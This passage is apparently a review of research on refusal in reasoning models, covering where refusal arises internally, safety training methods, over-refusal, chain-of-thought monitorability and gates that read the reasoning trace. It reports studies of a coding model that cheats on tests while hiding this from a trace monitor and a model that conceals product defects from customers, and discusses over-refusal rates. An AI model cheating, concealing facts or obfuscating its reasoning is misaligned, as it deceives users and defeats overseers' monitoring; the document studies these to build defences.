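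### Refusal words at the start of the answer

Besides attention, each layer contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes the hidden state at each token separately. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) compared what the two components contribute to a refusal. They found that attention carries more of the information about whether a request is harmful, especially in early layers, while MLPs do more to make refusal words likely.

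To measure this, they converted hidden states into next-word probabilities, as if the model stopped at that layer. They then compared words typical of refusals with words typical of compliance:

$$\text{refusal evidence}(h)=\log\frac{P_h(\text{refusal words})}{P_h(\text{compliance words})}$$

If refusal words have a total probability of 60 per cent and compliance words 20 per cent, the refusal evidence is the log of their ratio, log 3, or about 1.1. An MLP's refusal writing is the increase in this number from just before the MLP acts to just after. For each layer, Weng and colleagues subtracted the average refusal writing on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones, then added up the differences across all layers. A high total means the MLPs push towards refusal words much more strongly when the request is harmful.

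They followed this total through the responses of six Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. Refusal writing was weak a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the trace, and it did not build up. It jumped to a median of 16.76 at the position that produces the first word of the answer. With thinking off, the median at the same position was 13.94. The attention layers showed no comparable rise.

The choice of words could have produced this pattern, so the researchers repeated the measurement in Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B with three other word lists. Two of these came from words each model had used in its refusals and helpful answers to a separate set of requests. With all four lists, refusal writing was stronger at the start of the answer than at any of the three points inside the trace, by 10.0 to 26.5. It also rose between the start of the assistant's turn and the start of the answer with thinking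 off, when only an empty thinking block lies between them, so the increase doesn't require a written trace.

This does not necessarily contradict *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, in which the refusal signal is high during the trace and low at the end, because the two studies measure different things in mostly different models. The refusal probe in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* can respond to harmful subject matter anywhere in the text, while Weng and colleagues' measure of refusal writing responds only to words that the model might produce next. The drop is also specific to poorly aligned models, and Weng and colleagues followed only Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models through the trace, and none of the R1 distillations.

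The low values inside the trace also don't mean that the model is undecided. Halfway through a trace, the next word belongs to the reasoning, so "Sorry" would be unlikely there even if the model were certain to refuse. Yang and colleagues found the same pattern at the start of the trace, where the deep layers made openings such as "Okay" and "Alright" more likely and "I" and "Sorry" less likely, whether the response ended in refusal or gave harmful instructions.

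The layer at which refusal words appear is no better guide to when the model decides to refuse. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) examined 17 refusals by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28 layers and no separate trace. The word "sorry" became the most likely prediction only around layer 22 or 23. The paper notes that this doesn't identify where the model decides to refuse.

### Changing the computation at the boundary

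Weng and colleagues also paired 100 harmful requests with 100 similar harmless ones and copied the attention outputs of selected layers from the harmful run into the harmless run, just before the first word of the answer. In a third condition, they made the same change but restored the original MLP outputs in selected layers, most of them later in the network. The table shows how many of the 100 harmless requests the models refused in each condition.

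| Model | Thinking | Unchanged | Attention outputs copied | Copied, with MLP outputs restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Off | 11 | 39 | 14 |
| Qwen3-8B | On | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| Gemma4-12B | Off | 14 | 58 | 16 |
| Gemma4-12B | On | 8 | 9 | 8 |

With thinking off, the copied information about harm produced many more refusals, and restoring the MLP outputs removed nearly all of the increase. This supports the idea that attention supplies evidence of harm and MLPs turn it into a refusal. In Qwen3.5-9B, however, copying the attention outputs didn't raise the number of refusals with thinking on or off.

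With thinking on, the same kind of intervention had almost no effect on what the models did. One plausible explanation is that a model can draw on the whole finished trace when it answers, and the intervention doesn't change that trace. If the model has already concluded in the trace that the request is harmless, a brief intervention just before the answer may not overturn that conclusion. However, the researchers chose the layers separately for each mode, so differences between those layers may also have contributed.

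The effect of training fits the same account. MLP refusal writing increased in all 18 pairs of models compared before and after training to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The ability to tell harmful from harmless requests did not improve systematically, because it was already present before training. A model can therefore recognise a harmful request and still lack a reliable way to turn that recognition into a refusal. This could explain the drop in refusal scores in the small R1 distillations, which have no documented safety training of their own.

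### Telling harmful and harmless requests apart

Zhou and colleagues measured how similar hidden states were for harmful and harmless requests at the start of the trace and at the start of the answer. They formed 500 mixed pairs from 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests and calculated the similarity within each pair at every layer. In the deeper layers, the hidden states for harmful and harmless requests were much less similar at the start of the answer than at the start of the trace.

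They also placed the last layer's hidden states for 300 harmful and 300 harmless requests on a two-dimensional map and measured the distance between the centres of the two groups.

| Model | Distance at start of trace | Distance at start of answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek distillation, Llama 8B | 18.6 | 49.6 |
| DeepSeek distillation, Qwen2 14B | 8.5 | 59.1 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 15.2 | 64.1 |

The two groups are about three to seven times as far apart at the start of the answer. But for this second reading, the researchers inserted the tags so that the model skipped its thinking. The comparison therefore shows that a model separates the requests more strongly when it is about to answer than when it is about to think. It doesn't show whether a real trace would sharpen or blur the distinction.

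This comparison and Weng and colleagues' results with thinking turned off both suggest that being about to answer is enough to trigger a safety-related response, even if the model hasn't reasoned about the request first.

A model can also separate the two groups without refusing the harmful requests. The 14B distillation separates them widely at the start of the answer, yet it gave far more unsafe answers than gpt-oss-20B in the tests described earlier. Distances on separate maps aren't strictly comparable, but the 14B model clearly has the information it would need to treat harmful requests differently.

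Zhou and colleagues suggest that the separation is stronger at the answer because reinforcement learning usually rewards only safe answers and leaves the reasoning unsupervised. This explanation fits two of their three models poorly, because those two are distillations, which learned by imitation without reinforcement learning of their own. A simpler possibility is that nearly every model has learned to begin its answers to harmful and harmless requests differently, while its reasoning traces tend to begin in much the same way for both.

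### Whether refusal is lost, strengthened or computed afresh

If models often lose a refusal at the boundary, we should see many overrides, in which an unsafe answer follows a refusing trace. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* doesn't sort its traces by what they conclude, so it can't show how many of the drops are overrides. In the sample from the 14B distillation, overrides made up at most about a fifth of the unsafe answers. If the score also drops before most of that model's other unsafe answers, the drop usually follows a trace that never decided to refuse. Models may still lose a refusal at the boundary in some cases, but the drop alone isn't enough to identify those cases.

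There is better evidence that refusal strengthens at the boundary, at least in Qwen3 models. Their refusal writing rises sharply there with every word list tested, and the refusal probe shows little or no drop in Qwen3-Thinking. Part of this rise comes from the model starting to put a decision into words, so the size of the rise doesn't show how much of the decision was still open.

Models can also compute a refusal without relying on a trace, since they still refuse with thinking off. When there is a trace, the computation at the end of thinking takes it into account to a degree that varies between models. The resampling results suggest that this happens reliably in gpt-oss-20B but less reliably in the R1 distillations, where the text of a trace doesn't always show whether the model will refuse.

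The hidden state at the last closing token could provide some of the missing information. It is available before the model writes any of the answer, and the refusal probe was trained at that position. If the trace refuses but the probe score is low, the answer may override the refusal. Only someone with access to the model's internals could use this warning. The score would also be most informative about the opening of the answer, so it could miss a reply that begins with an apology and then helps anyway.

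## Training the trace and the answer to agree

Hidden states can provide a warning only after a model has started to go wrong. Developers can also train the model to refuse in its trace when it should, and to give an answer that matches the trace. The training methods differ mainly in whether they reward the answer, the trace, both, or how well the trace predicts the answer.

### Imitating safe traces

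Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, teaches a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. A model first writes traces and answers with the rules in its prompt. OpenAI then trains on these examples with the rules removed, so the model learns to recall and apply them. In a second stage, reinforcement learning rewards answers that a judge finds follow the rules. The judge doesn't see the trace, because OpenAI wanted to avoid teaching the model to write deceptive traces. OpenAI developed the method for its o-series reasoning models and later used it for gpt-oss.

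A simpler approach is to fine-tune a model on a fixed set of safe traces and answers. *SafeChain* and STAR-1 each provide such a set; STAR-1 has about 1,000 examples, whose traces refer to safety policies. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, compared the two on the 7B distillation of R1. The original model gave safe answers to 53 per cent of harmful requests from WildJailbreak and refused 5 per cent of harmless ones in three other tests. Training on SafeChain raised the share of safe answers to 59 per cent and lowered refusals of harmless requests to 2 per cent. Training on STAR-1 raised safe answers to 90 per cent, but it also raised refusals of harmless requests to 35 per cent.

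Imitation doesn't ensure that the answer follows the trace. Zhou and colleagues trained the 14B distillation on STAR-1 and gave it 500 harmful SafeChain requests under ordinary prompting. The share of traces with a refusing sentence rose from 34 to 43 per cent, and the share of safe answers rose from 64 to 67 per cent. But contradictions between trace and answer also rose, from 20 to 29 per cent of responses. Since refusing traces increased more than safe answers did, some of the new contradictions may be overrides, though the paper doesn't report how many. Training the same model on SafeChain data instead of STAR-1 cut contradictions to 11 per cent.

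Zhou and colleagues suggest that imitation is unreliable because the model is trained only on finished traces it did not generate, but in use it has to continue its own. A small early deviation can lead to a trace unlike any it was trained on.

### Rewarding only the answer

Reinforcement learning avoids this mismatch because the model learns from traces it writes itself. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) use RECAP, a method that scores only the final answer. Some training traces begin with another model's flawed reasoning, which is unsafe for harmful requests and overcautious for harmless ones. The model being trained writes the rest and earns a high reward only if it still gives a good answer.

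RECAP improved safety on openly harmful requests by an average of 12.3 per cent and helpfulness on harmless ones by 7.8 per cent, compared with the same reinforcement learning without flawed starts. The trained models also corrected their own reasoning more often. However, the reward is the same whether the model corrects itself in the trace or only in the answer, so RECAP gives the model no direct incentive to refuse in the trace.

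### Rewarding the trace as well

Zhou and colleagues designed SARA to add that incentive. For a harmful request, the reward is:

$$R=\tfrac12\,R_{\text{cot}}\cdot R_{\text{SA}}+\tfrac12\,R_{\text{ans}},\qquad R_{\text{SA}}=1-\frac{k}{N}$$

A separate model scores the safety of the whole trace (*R*_cot) and of the answer (*R*_ans) from 0 to 1. The trace has *N* sentences, and *k* of them come before the first one that recognises the harm and declines. If no sentence does so, *R*_SA is zero.

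Suppose a trace has 20 sentences and the first refusal is in the fifth. Then *k* is 4 and *R*_SA is 0.8. The table compares this trace with one that contains no refusal, using invented safety scores.

| Trace | Answer | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses in fifth sentence | Safe | ½ × 0.9 × 0.8 + ½ × 0.95 | 0.835 |
| Never refuses | Safe | ½ × 0.3 × 0 + ½ × 0.95 | 0.475 |
| Refuses in fifth sentence | Unsafe | ½ × 0.9 × 0.8 + ½ × 0.1 | 0.41 |
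| Never refuses | Unsafe | ½ × 0.3 × 0 + ½ × 0.1 | 0.05 |

The formula has no term that compares the trace with the answer. It pushes both towards safety, so they agree if both become safe. An override scores 0.41 and a miss only 0.05, although the user receives an unsafe answer in both cases. SARA samples four responses per request and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If three were misses and one was an override, training would reinforce the override.

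The reward also favours early refusals. If the same trace first refused in its sixteenth sentence, *R*_SA would be 0.25 and the total reward would fall from 0.835 to about 0.59, even if the answer were equally safe. This discourages long reasoning before a decision.

Zhou and colleagues trained two DeepSeek distillations with RECAP and SARA on the same 2,000 requests, half of them harmless. They also trained versions without flawed starts. The table gives results for 500 harmful SafeChain requests under ordinary prompting.

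| Model | Training | Refusing sentence in trace | Safe answers | Contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | None | 56.6% | 79.8% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | RECAP | 71.0% | 98.8% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | SARA | 72.8% | 95.4% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | RECAP, no flawed starts | 75.2% | 99.2% | 1.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | SARA, no flawed starts | 89.0% | 97.8% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2 14B | None | 33.8% | 64.0% | 20.2% |
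| Qwen2 14B | RECAP | 75.8% | 96.6% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2 14B | SARA | 80.4% | 95.0% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2 14B | RECAP, no flawed starts | 81.6% | 96.6% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2 14B | SARA, no flawed starts | 90.2% | 95.2% | 4.6% |

With flawed starts, SARA and RECAP are almost equally consistent. SARA produces refusing traces slightly more often on the 8B model and clearly more often on the 14B model, but its answers are slightly less safe on both. The 8B difference in traces depends on the judge. The model that scored refusing sentences in this test was also used to reward them during SARA's training, so Zhou and colleagues repeated the count with two other judges. SARA was 3 points ahead of RECAP with one and 2.8 points behind with the other.

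SARA's advantage over RECAP is larger without flawed starts. In that setting, it produces refusing traces more often than RECAP does, by 14 percentage points on the 8B model and 9 on the 14B model. Flawed starts help against deliberate attacks, but they made SARA's traces and answers less safe under ordinary prompting.

RECAP also increased the share of refusing traces, although it never rewarded them. Without flawed starts, the share rose from 34 to 82 per cent in the 14B model. Rewarding safe answers evidently changes the trace too.

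Training the trace has a less dependable effect on the answer. When Zhou and colleagues rewarded the 8B model only for refusing early in its trace, 71 per cent of traces contained a refusing sentence and 87 per cent of answers were safe, compared with 99 per cent of answers under RECAP. The trace and the answer contradicted each other in 8 per cent of responses.

Sun and colleagues' method, SAVeR², rewards agreement directly. When a request is harmful, it adds up four scores for the response: whether the trace assesses the risk, whether the whole response is free of harmful content, whether the trace and answer agree, and whether the answer offers useful alternatives. ACTR's consistency reward can go to a response whose trace and answer are both harmful. SAVeR² also rewards agreement in that case, but the response loses the reward for being free of harmful content.

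Sun and colleagues measured the result with Beyond Safe Answers, a benchmark that checks whether a trace shows real awareness of the risk. When they trained the 7B distillation with a single safety reward for the whole response, 98.8 per cent of its answers were safe, but only 27 per cent of its traces passed. With SAVeR², 98.9 per cent of answers were safe and 78 per cent of traces passed. Testing only the answers would show almost no difference between these models, but a gate that relied on the traces would work far better with the second.

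Removing the agreement reward lowered a combined score for traces and answers from 78 to 48. Removing the reward for harmless content lowered it to 46, so the improvement doesn't come from the agreement reward alone.

### Drafting an answer and checking it

Answer-Then-Check, a design from *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), comes closest to a checkpoint inside the model. The model begins its trace by summarizing the answer it would give, then checks this draft against safety policies. After the trace, it gives the full answer if the draft passed or a short refusal if it failed. The user sees only that answer or refusal. Cao and colleagues argue that a draft answer usually makes the harm obvious, even when the user has disguised the purpose of the request.

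Cao and colleagues built a training set of about 80,000 examples, including roughly 35,000 harmful requests. A model without safety training wrote draft answers to the harmful requests, and a general-purpose model explained which policy each draft broke. The researchers removed examples with inconsistent checks, such as a draft judged unsafe although it broke no policy. They report that the trained models outperformed 13 other defences with little over-refusal, and that 500 examples worked about as well as the full set. For requests about self-harm, the examples teach the model to reply supportively instead of refusing.

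The check gives the model something definite to judge in its trace, and the verdict comes just before the answer. But the link between an unsafe draft and a refusal is only a learned pattern, so the model can still write an answer it has just judged unsafe. The full answer may also contain details that the summary left out. And models tend to judge their own work too leniently, as *Self-Attribution Bias* found.

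Two variants affect what the check can catch. The adaptive version adds 1,000 ordinary examples without a draft, so the model answers everyday questions directly, which is faster. If the model treats a harmful request as an everyday one, it may skip the check. The other variant uses reinforcement learning to make the drafts themselves safer. This reduces harmful text in the trace, but if the draft is already a refusal, the check has no harmful text to catch, and safety again depends on how the model first interprets the request.

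### Rewarding harmful thinking before a safe answer

SARA penalises harmful reasoning, whereas Kim and Kumar reward a limited amount of it to help the model tell ambiguous requests from dangerous ones. On a harmful request, the reward for the trace is its harmfulness score from OpenAI's moderation service, capped at 0.3. The reward for the answer is 1 minus its own harmfulness score. If the trace scores 0.5 and the answer 0.02, the rewards are 0.3 and 0.98. On a harmless request, Kim and Kumar reward the model only for being helpful.

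Kim and Kumar first added the two rewards and applied the total to every token. The reasoning became steadily more harmful, even on harmless requests, and the answers to those requests became less helpful. They then excluded from training any response whose answer was already as safe as possible, but this made the reasoning less harmful, because safe answers tended to follow safe traces. Training became stable only when they applied each reward to its own part of the response.

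The resulting model, SEAR-1.5B, scored 0.930 on a measure that combines resistance to attacks with helpfulness on harmless requests. A model trained the same way but rewarded only for its answer scored 0.892, and TARS-7B, a larger safety-trained model, scored 0.909.

This design makes harmful text in the trace a poor warning sign. A gate could still look for a decision to decline at the end of the trace, as in Kim and Kumar's published example. But the trace reward measures only harmfulness, so a trace without such a decision gets just as much reward. Kim and Kumar show that the model often answers safely after harmful reasoning, but not how often it decides to decline before the trace ends.

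### Choosing examples by the refusal drop

*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* changes the training examples rather than the reward. The researchers chose the 700 examples on which the refusal score fell most sharply at the end of thinking. Fine-tuning on them cut harmful outputs on JailbreakBench from about 32 per cent to between 3 and 5 per cent. This was about as effective as training on the full set, which was more than 50 times as large.

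The method may work even if a drop in the score doesn't mean that the model has abandoned a decision to refuse. If the score mainly reflects recognition of harm, a large drop identifies requests that the model recognises as harmful but is about to answer anyway. These requests would be useful training examples under either interpretation.

### Over-refusal and weaker reasoning

Ri and colleagues tested nine defences on four open models. Three insert safety reminders into the trace while the model is running, and six retrain the model. In none of the 36 combinations did the model both comply with fewer harmful requests and refuse fewer harmless ones. Most gains on harmful requests came with more over-refusal. STAR-1 shows how much the effect depends on the model:

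| Model | Complied with harmful requests, before and after | Refused harmless requests, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% → 41.0% | 6.0% → 45.5% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% → 39.2% | 21.2% → 49.8% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% → 35.8% | 38.5% → 45.3% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 26.5% → 71.7% | 44.9% → 14.8% |

STAR-1 made gpt-oss-20B much less safe. OpenAI had already trained this model with deliberative alignment, and fine-tuning on another model's traces may have undone some of that training.

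Few of the defences made the reasoning affect the answer more. In 22 of 24 comparisons, the three that insert reminders reduced both the number of times a trace switched between refusal and compliance and the number of switches that affected the answer. ThinkSafe and STAIR, which train a model on its own traces, also reduced both. STAR-1 and SafeKey, which use traces from elsewhere, reduced the total number of switches but left the number that affected the answer about the same.

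Fewer switches aren't necessarily bad for a gate, since it can still detect an early refusal. The over-refusal is a more serious problem, because a gate would enforce the needless refusals too.

Ri and colleagues did not test RECAP, SARA or Answer-Then-Check. SARA is a partial exception to the pattern they found. On OR-Bench-hard, a set of harmless requests that sound alarming, it raised the 8B model's share of helpful answers from 68 to 91 per cent and also made the model safer. The 14B model already answered 98 per cent of these requests helpfully, and SARA lowered that share by a point. Much of the 8B model's gain probably comes from the harmless requests that make up half of SARA's training set. SAVeR² refused 48 per cent of harmless requests when trained without such examples and 22 per cent when trained with them, though adding them lowered its safety score by about 3 points.

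Safety training can also weaken a model's reasoning. The 2025 paper *Safety Tax* named this effect after finding that reasoning models became safer but less capable when developers added safety training at the end of training. Sun and colleagues define the tax as the fall in reasoning performance, or zero if there is no fall. In their tests, STAR-1 lowered the average score on five maths, coding and knowledge benchmarks from 65.5 to 61.5 for the 7B distilled model and from 73.4 to 68.7 for the 14B one. One of the benchmarks has only 30 problems, so small differences in these averages mean little.

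SAVeR² reduces the tax by adjusting the training updates. Let *g*_s be the change to the model's weights that would improve safety and *g*_r the change that would improve reasoning. When the two conflict, the method removes the part of *g*_s that works against *g*_r:

$$\tilde g_s=g_s-\frac{\min(0,\langle g_s,g_r\rangle)}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\,g_r$$

If the safety update *g*_s is (1, −1) and the reasoning update *g*_r is (0, 1), the corrected safety update is (1, 0), which no longer reverses the reasoning update. This is only approximately true because each update is a finite step. After training, the 7B model's average was 0.7 points below the original, and the 14B model's was 0.5 points above it.

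### The dispute over rewarding traces

Zhou et al. and Sun et al. argue that a trace needs its own reward, because rewarding only the answer can leave unsafe reasoning in place. The objection is that such a reward may only teach a model to write traces that look safe. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* describes the trace as a private space where the model can think without being punished. On this view, a trace is useful to a monitor because the model has no reason to hide anything in it.

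In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, researchers deliberately trained a coding model to pass visible tests while evading a monitor that read its trace. The model cheated on 86 per cent of tasks, and the monitor caught 1.4 per cent of the cheating.

That model was rewarded for cheating as long as its trace didn't reveal it. SARA creates much less of this incentive because it also scores the answer, so a harmful answer lowers the reward however safe the trace looks. The incentive is stronger when the scorer can't recognise a bad answer or action. A model might also keep writing safe-looking traces on other tasks. Zhou and colleagues did not test tool use or long-term deception, where this would matter most.

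Leaving the trace unrewarded doesn't fully protect it either. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* identifies two ways a reward for safe-looking answers can affect the trace. The model may generalise and make its traces look safe too. And if a safe-looking trace makes a safe answer more likely, training reinforces the trace along with the answer. The rise in refusing traces under RECAP fits this account, though those traces may also have become safer in substance. The paper's two countermeasures improved both monitorability and task performance compared with ordinary training.

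Developers may also put pressure on traces by accident. Traces are known to become less monitorable when they leak into the material being graded. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) adds another cause, which is rewards that fail to capture what the developer wants.

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results can make traces more monitorable, even when it isn't designed to. But in the more monitorable models, the answer often attended less to the trace and more to the prompt. A trace can therefore become more useful to a reader without having more influence on the answer.

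In *Learning to Be Monitored*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) train a model to write traces that are easy to monitor. They give the model tasks with and without an added influence, such as a suggested answer, and teach it to describe the role the influence played. One of their three versions uses a judge's verdict on the trace as a reward. The other two have the model imitate a copy of itself that received extra guidance. All three generally made traces easier to monitor.

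The size of the improvement is uncertain, because a model might have given the same answer without the influence. Suppose a hint raises the rate of an answer from 30 to 60 per cent. The hint then caused at least half of the cases in which the model gave that answer. If a monitor flags 70 per cent of all those cases, it may have caught every one the hint caused, or only 40 per cent of them. Fu and colleagues therefore report scores based on both limits. In one test, training raised the upper score by 12 points and lowered the lower one by 6.

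### Rewarding informative traces

*Monitorability Is Trainable*, from October 2026, proposes a reward that needs neither a monitor nor labels for good and bad behaviour. It pays the model for traces that make its own answers more predictable. For each prompt *x*, the model writes *n* traces *r* and an answer *a* after each one. The reward for response *i* is:

$$\text{reward}_i=\frac{1}{|a_i|}\left[\log p(a_i\mid x,r_i)-\log\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}p(a_i\mid x,r_k)\right]$$

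The length of the answer in tokens is |*a*ᵢ|. If there are two traces, and an answer has a probability of 0.9 after its own trace and 0.1 after the other, the average is 0.5 and the bracket is log(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59. If the answer is equally likely after both traces, the reward is zero. The reward is also zero if a model refuses in the same words after every trace, whatever the traces contain, so it has little effect on requests the model is already certain to refuse.

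The researchers cap the reward for the most informative traces so that training focuses on the less informative ones. They also penalise changes in how the model answers after a given trace, which discourages the model from developing a code that only it can read.

They first tested the method on three models whose traces had become less useful to a monitor:

- Training gpt-oss-120B to write shorter traces had lowered its monitorability on science questions from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The new training recovered 56 per cent of this loss and kept 80 per cent of the saving in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24 per cent.
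- The coding model that hid its cheating went from cheating on 86 per cent of tasks to 27 per cent. The monitor caught 37 per cent of the remaining cases, up from 1.4 per cent, with few additional false alarms.
- A version of gpt-oss-120B had learned to conceal product defects from customers and to disguise this in its traces. It denied known defects in 56 per cent of cases before the training and 25 per cent afterwards. The monitor's detection rate for the remaining denials rose from 40 to 93 per cent.

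In the last two models, both the behaviour and the traces improved, but the monitor still missed more than 60 per cent of the coding model's remaining cheating.

The researchers also trained the 7B distillation of R1 on harmful requests without first damaging its traces. A monitor then predicted from partial traces whether the answer would be safe. Its accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe answers, rose from 64 to 75 per cent on HarmBench and from 68 to 73 per cent on StrongReject. The traces' measured influence on the answers did not increase. The monitor's accuracy rose because fewer safe answers followed partial traces that contained a plan to comply, a combination that causes false alarms. The paper does not report whether the training also reduced overrides.

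## Adding an outside check that reads the trace

Training makes a safe answer more likely after a refusing trace but doesn't guarantee one. A gate can stop an unsafe answer from reaching the user because it is separate software that the model doesn't control. It withholds the answer while a checker examines the trace, then determines what the user receives. The protection depends on how accurately the checker judges traces and whether the traces contain the evidence it needs.

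### How a gate works

Suppose a model has just finished thinking about the request for an email that would trick bank customers. A gate then works in four steps:

1. Capture the trace. The serving software finds the closing delimiter and copies the text before it.
2. Score the trace. A text classifier reads the words, or a probe reads the hidden states, and returns a number such as the probability that the trace refuses.
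3. Hold the answer. The software pauses the model at the delimiter, or lets it continue and stores the answer where the user can't see it.
4. Decide. The software releases the answer, replaces it with a standard refusal, or escalates the case to a person or a slower, more capable checker.

Many businesses can't check the trace themselves because they don't have access to it. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), which reviews the monitoring features that AI companies offer, OpenAI's customers receive summaries of the reasoning and a count of its tokens, but not the trace. OpenAI can check the full trace, but a customer could only check the summary, which may omit the model's decision to refuse.

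The scoring step has to check whether the model decided to decline and whether it planned to do something harmful, because the appropriate action depends on both.

| What the trace contains | What the gate can do |
|---|---|
| A final decision to decline | Replace the answer with a refusal, whatever the model wrote |
| A plan to help with something harmful | Block the answer or escalate the case |
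| Nothing suspicious | Release the answer, unless another check objects |
| No conclusion, or no trace at all | Send the request and answer to another check |

The last row covers cases where the software cut off the thinking, the delimiters are missing, or the model answered without thinking. Releasing these answers by default would leave a gap in the safeguard, however well the classifier works.

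### Delay and streaming

Chat services usually display an answer while the model is still writing it. A trace gate allows this, because the check can finish before the first word of the answer appears. Suppose a model thinks for 30 seconds and writes its answer in 8, and a classifier needs half a second. The user would see the first words after 30.5 seconds with a trace gate, but after 38.5 seconds with a filter that needs the complete answer. The filter could check the answer in pieces instead, but the user might then read the start of a harmful answer before the filter stopped it.

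A gate can also score the trace while the model is generating it, which saves computation if it stops a harmful response early. But a sentence's meaning may depend on what follows. R1's trace about breaking into a network described several attack methods before the refusal, and the self-persuading models' traces identified a crime before the decision to help. A gate that enforces refusals therefore has to wait for the trace's conclusion.

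### How accurately classifiers judge traces

*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guardrail models, which are classifiers designed to detect unsafe text. The test used 5,000 responses from Qwen3-8B, Gemma-4-E4B and versions of both edited to suppress refusals. Three larger models labelled every request, trace and answer as safe or unsafe, and the majority vote decided the final label.

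The main score, F1, combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of unsafe texts that the guardrail flags. A guardrail that flagged everything would get a fairly high F1 on this test, because about half of the texts are unsafe. The third column shows this baseline for each kind of text, calculated from the share of those texts that are unsafe.

| Text judged | Average F1 of the 18 guardrails | F1 from flagging everything | F1 of YuFeng-XGuard-8B |
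|---|---|---|---|
| Request | 75.8 | about 73 | 88.3 |
| Trace | 66.3 | about 63 | 84.3 |
| Answer | 70.5 | about 62 | 86.1 |

On traces, the average guardrail barely beat the baseline, and six of the 18 scored below it. The baselines for traces and answers are nearly equal, so the lower scores on traces suggest that traces are harder to judge. Scores on requests were higher partly because a larger share of the requests were unsafe. The contradiction rates reported earlier came from the Qwen3Guard family of classifiers. Its 8B version scored 83.6 on answers but only 75.7 on traces, which is another reason to treat those low rates with caution.

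YuFeng-XGuard-8B was the best guardrail on traces. It missed 13.7 per cent of the unsafe ones and flagged 15.8 per cent of the safe ones. Those error rates would be a problem in a service where most requests are harmless. If 100 of 10,000 traces were unsafe, the guardrail would catch about 86 of them and raise about 1,560 false alarms, so only one flag in 19 would be correct. A reviewer who spent two minutes on each flag would need 55 hours. The guardrail's explanations wouldn't save the reviewer much time, because they overlapped very little with the passages that the labelling models marked as evidence.

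Error rates might differ in a real service, because many of the test requests were attempts to get past safety training, and the guardrails did especially badly on some of them. TRACE also labels a trace by whether it contains unsafe content, so a trace that discusses a dangerous method can count as unsafe even if it ends in a refusal.

To keep false alarms manageable, a developer has to raise the score at which the gate acts, which means missing more unsafe traces. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, the 10,000 traces would produce only about 10 false alarms. The share of unsafe traces caught at that setting matters more than average accuracy. *Reasoning's Razor* (2026) found that letting a classifier reason before its verdict improved its overall accuracy in detecting unsafe text, but lowered the share it caught under strict limits on false alarms. So a developer can't assume that a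 checker that reasons first will make a better gate.

### Labelling individual sentences

*HarmThoughts* (Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses traces sentence by sentence. It contains 56,931 sentences from 1,018 traces by four open models. Each sentence has one of 16 labels for its role in the reasoning. People labelled 691 sentences, with good agreement, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 used those as examples to label the full collection.

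One label, refusal suppression, applies to sentences where the model recognises that it should refuse but carries on anyway. Another, performative safety, applies to warnings that accompany harmful help. A statement that an activity is illegal gets this label if the model then complies, but is labelled risk acknowledgement if the model then refuses. A checker that sees only one sentence at a time can't distinguish these two cases.

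Both text-based judges and activation probes became much less accurate as the labels became more specific, although training on the labelled sentences helped considerably. A gate needs only a few broad categories, so it can avoid some of this difficulty. But the benchmark can't measure how well a gate would recognise refusals, because Kakkar and colleagues kept only traces that an earlier dataset had rated harmful or partially harmful, and none of the 16 labels covers a decision to decline.

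Clear refusals are probably the easiest case for an outside check. In the human check of the DSAR labels described earlier, people usually agreed with the judge about the traces, even though the model under test contradicted itself unusually often. A gate that enforces refusals is therefore more realistic than one that detects every kind of harmful reasoning.

### Predicting the answer from text or activations

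Another approach is to train the checker to predict whether the answer will be safe, since the gate is meant to screen the answer. Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, compared predictions from the text of the trace with predictions from the model's activations. A simple linear probe on the activations outperformed every text-based method, including capable language models and human readers, and it worked well even before the trace was complete.

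Their result fits the evidence that hidden states at the start of a trace already contain much of the information about whether the model will refuse. A probe is also fast, because the model has already computed the hidden states. But the developer has to train a new probe for each model, and only someone with access to the model's internals can run it. A probe may also learn to detect dangerous subject matter instead of the coming decision, as the refusal probe may have done. A reviewer can then learn little from a high score, whereas a sentence from the trace shows what the model was considering.

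The two kinds of checker can complement each other. When the trace contains a refusal but the probe predicts an unsafe answer, that disagreement is a specific reason for the gate to hold the answer. Training for monitorability, described in the previous section, may help both checkers, since *Monitorability Is Trainable* reports better predictions from text monitors and from activation probes.

### Agents that think many times

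An agent may alternate between thinking and tool calls dozens of times in one task. A gate has to check each stretch of thinking before the action that follows it, because software can replace a bad answer but often can't undo a sent email or a deleted file.

Repeated checks multiply false alarms. If each check wrongly flags harmless thinking with probability *f*, and the errors are independent, the chance that a harmless task with *n* checks is interrupted at least once is:

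$$P(\text{at least one false alarm})=1-(1-f)^n$$

| False alarms per check | 20 checks | 100 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 15.8% | 97% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 10% |

In practice, errors within one task are likely to be correlated because the same subject matter keeps appearing. Fewer tasks would therefore be interrupted, but some of those would be interrupted repeatedly. Developers can reduce the burden by holding only actions that would be serious or hard to reverse and reviewing the rest afterwards.

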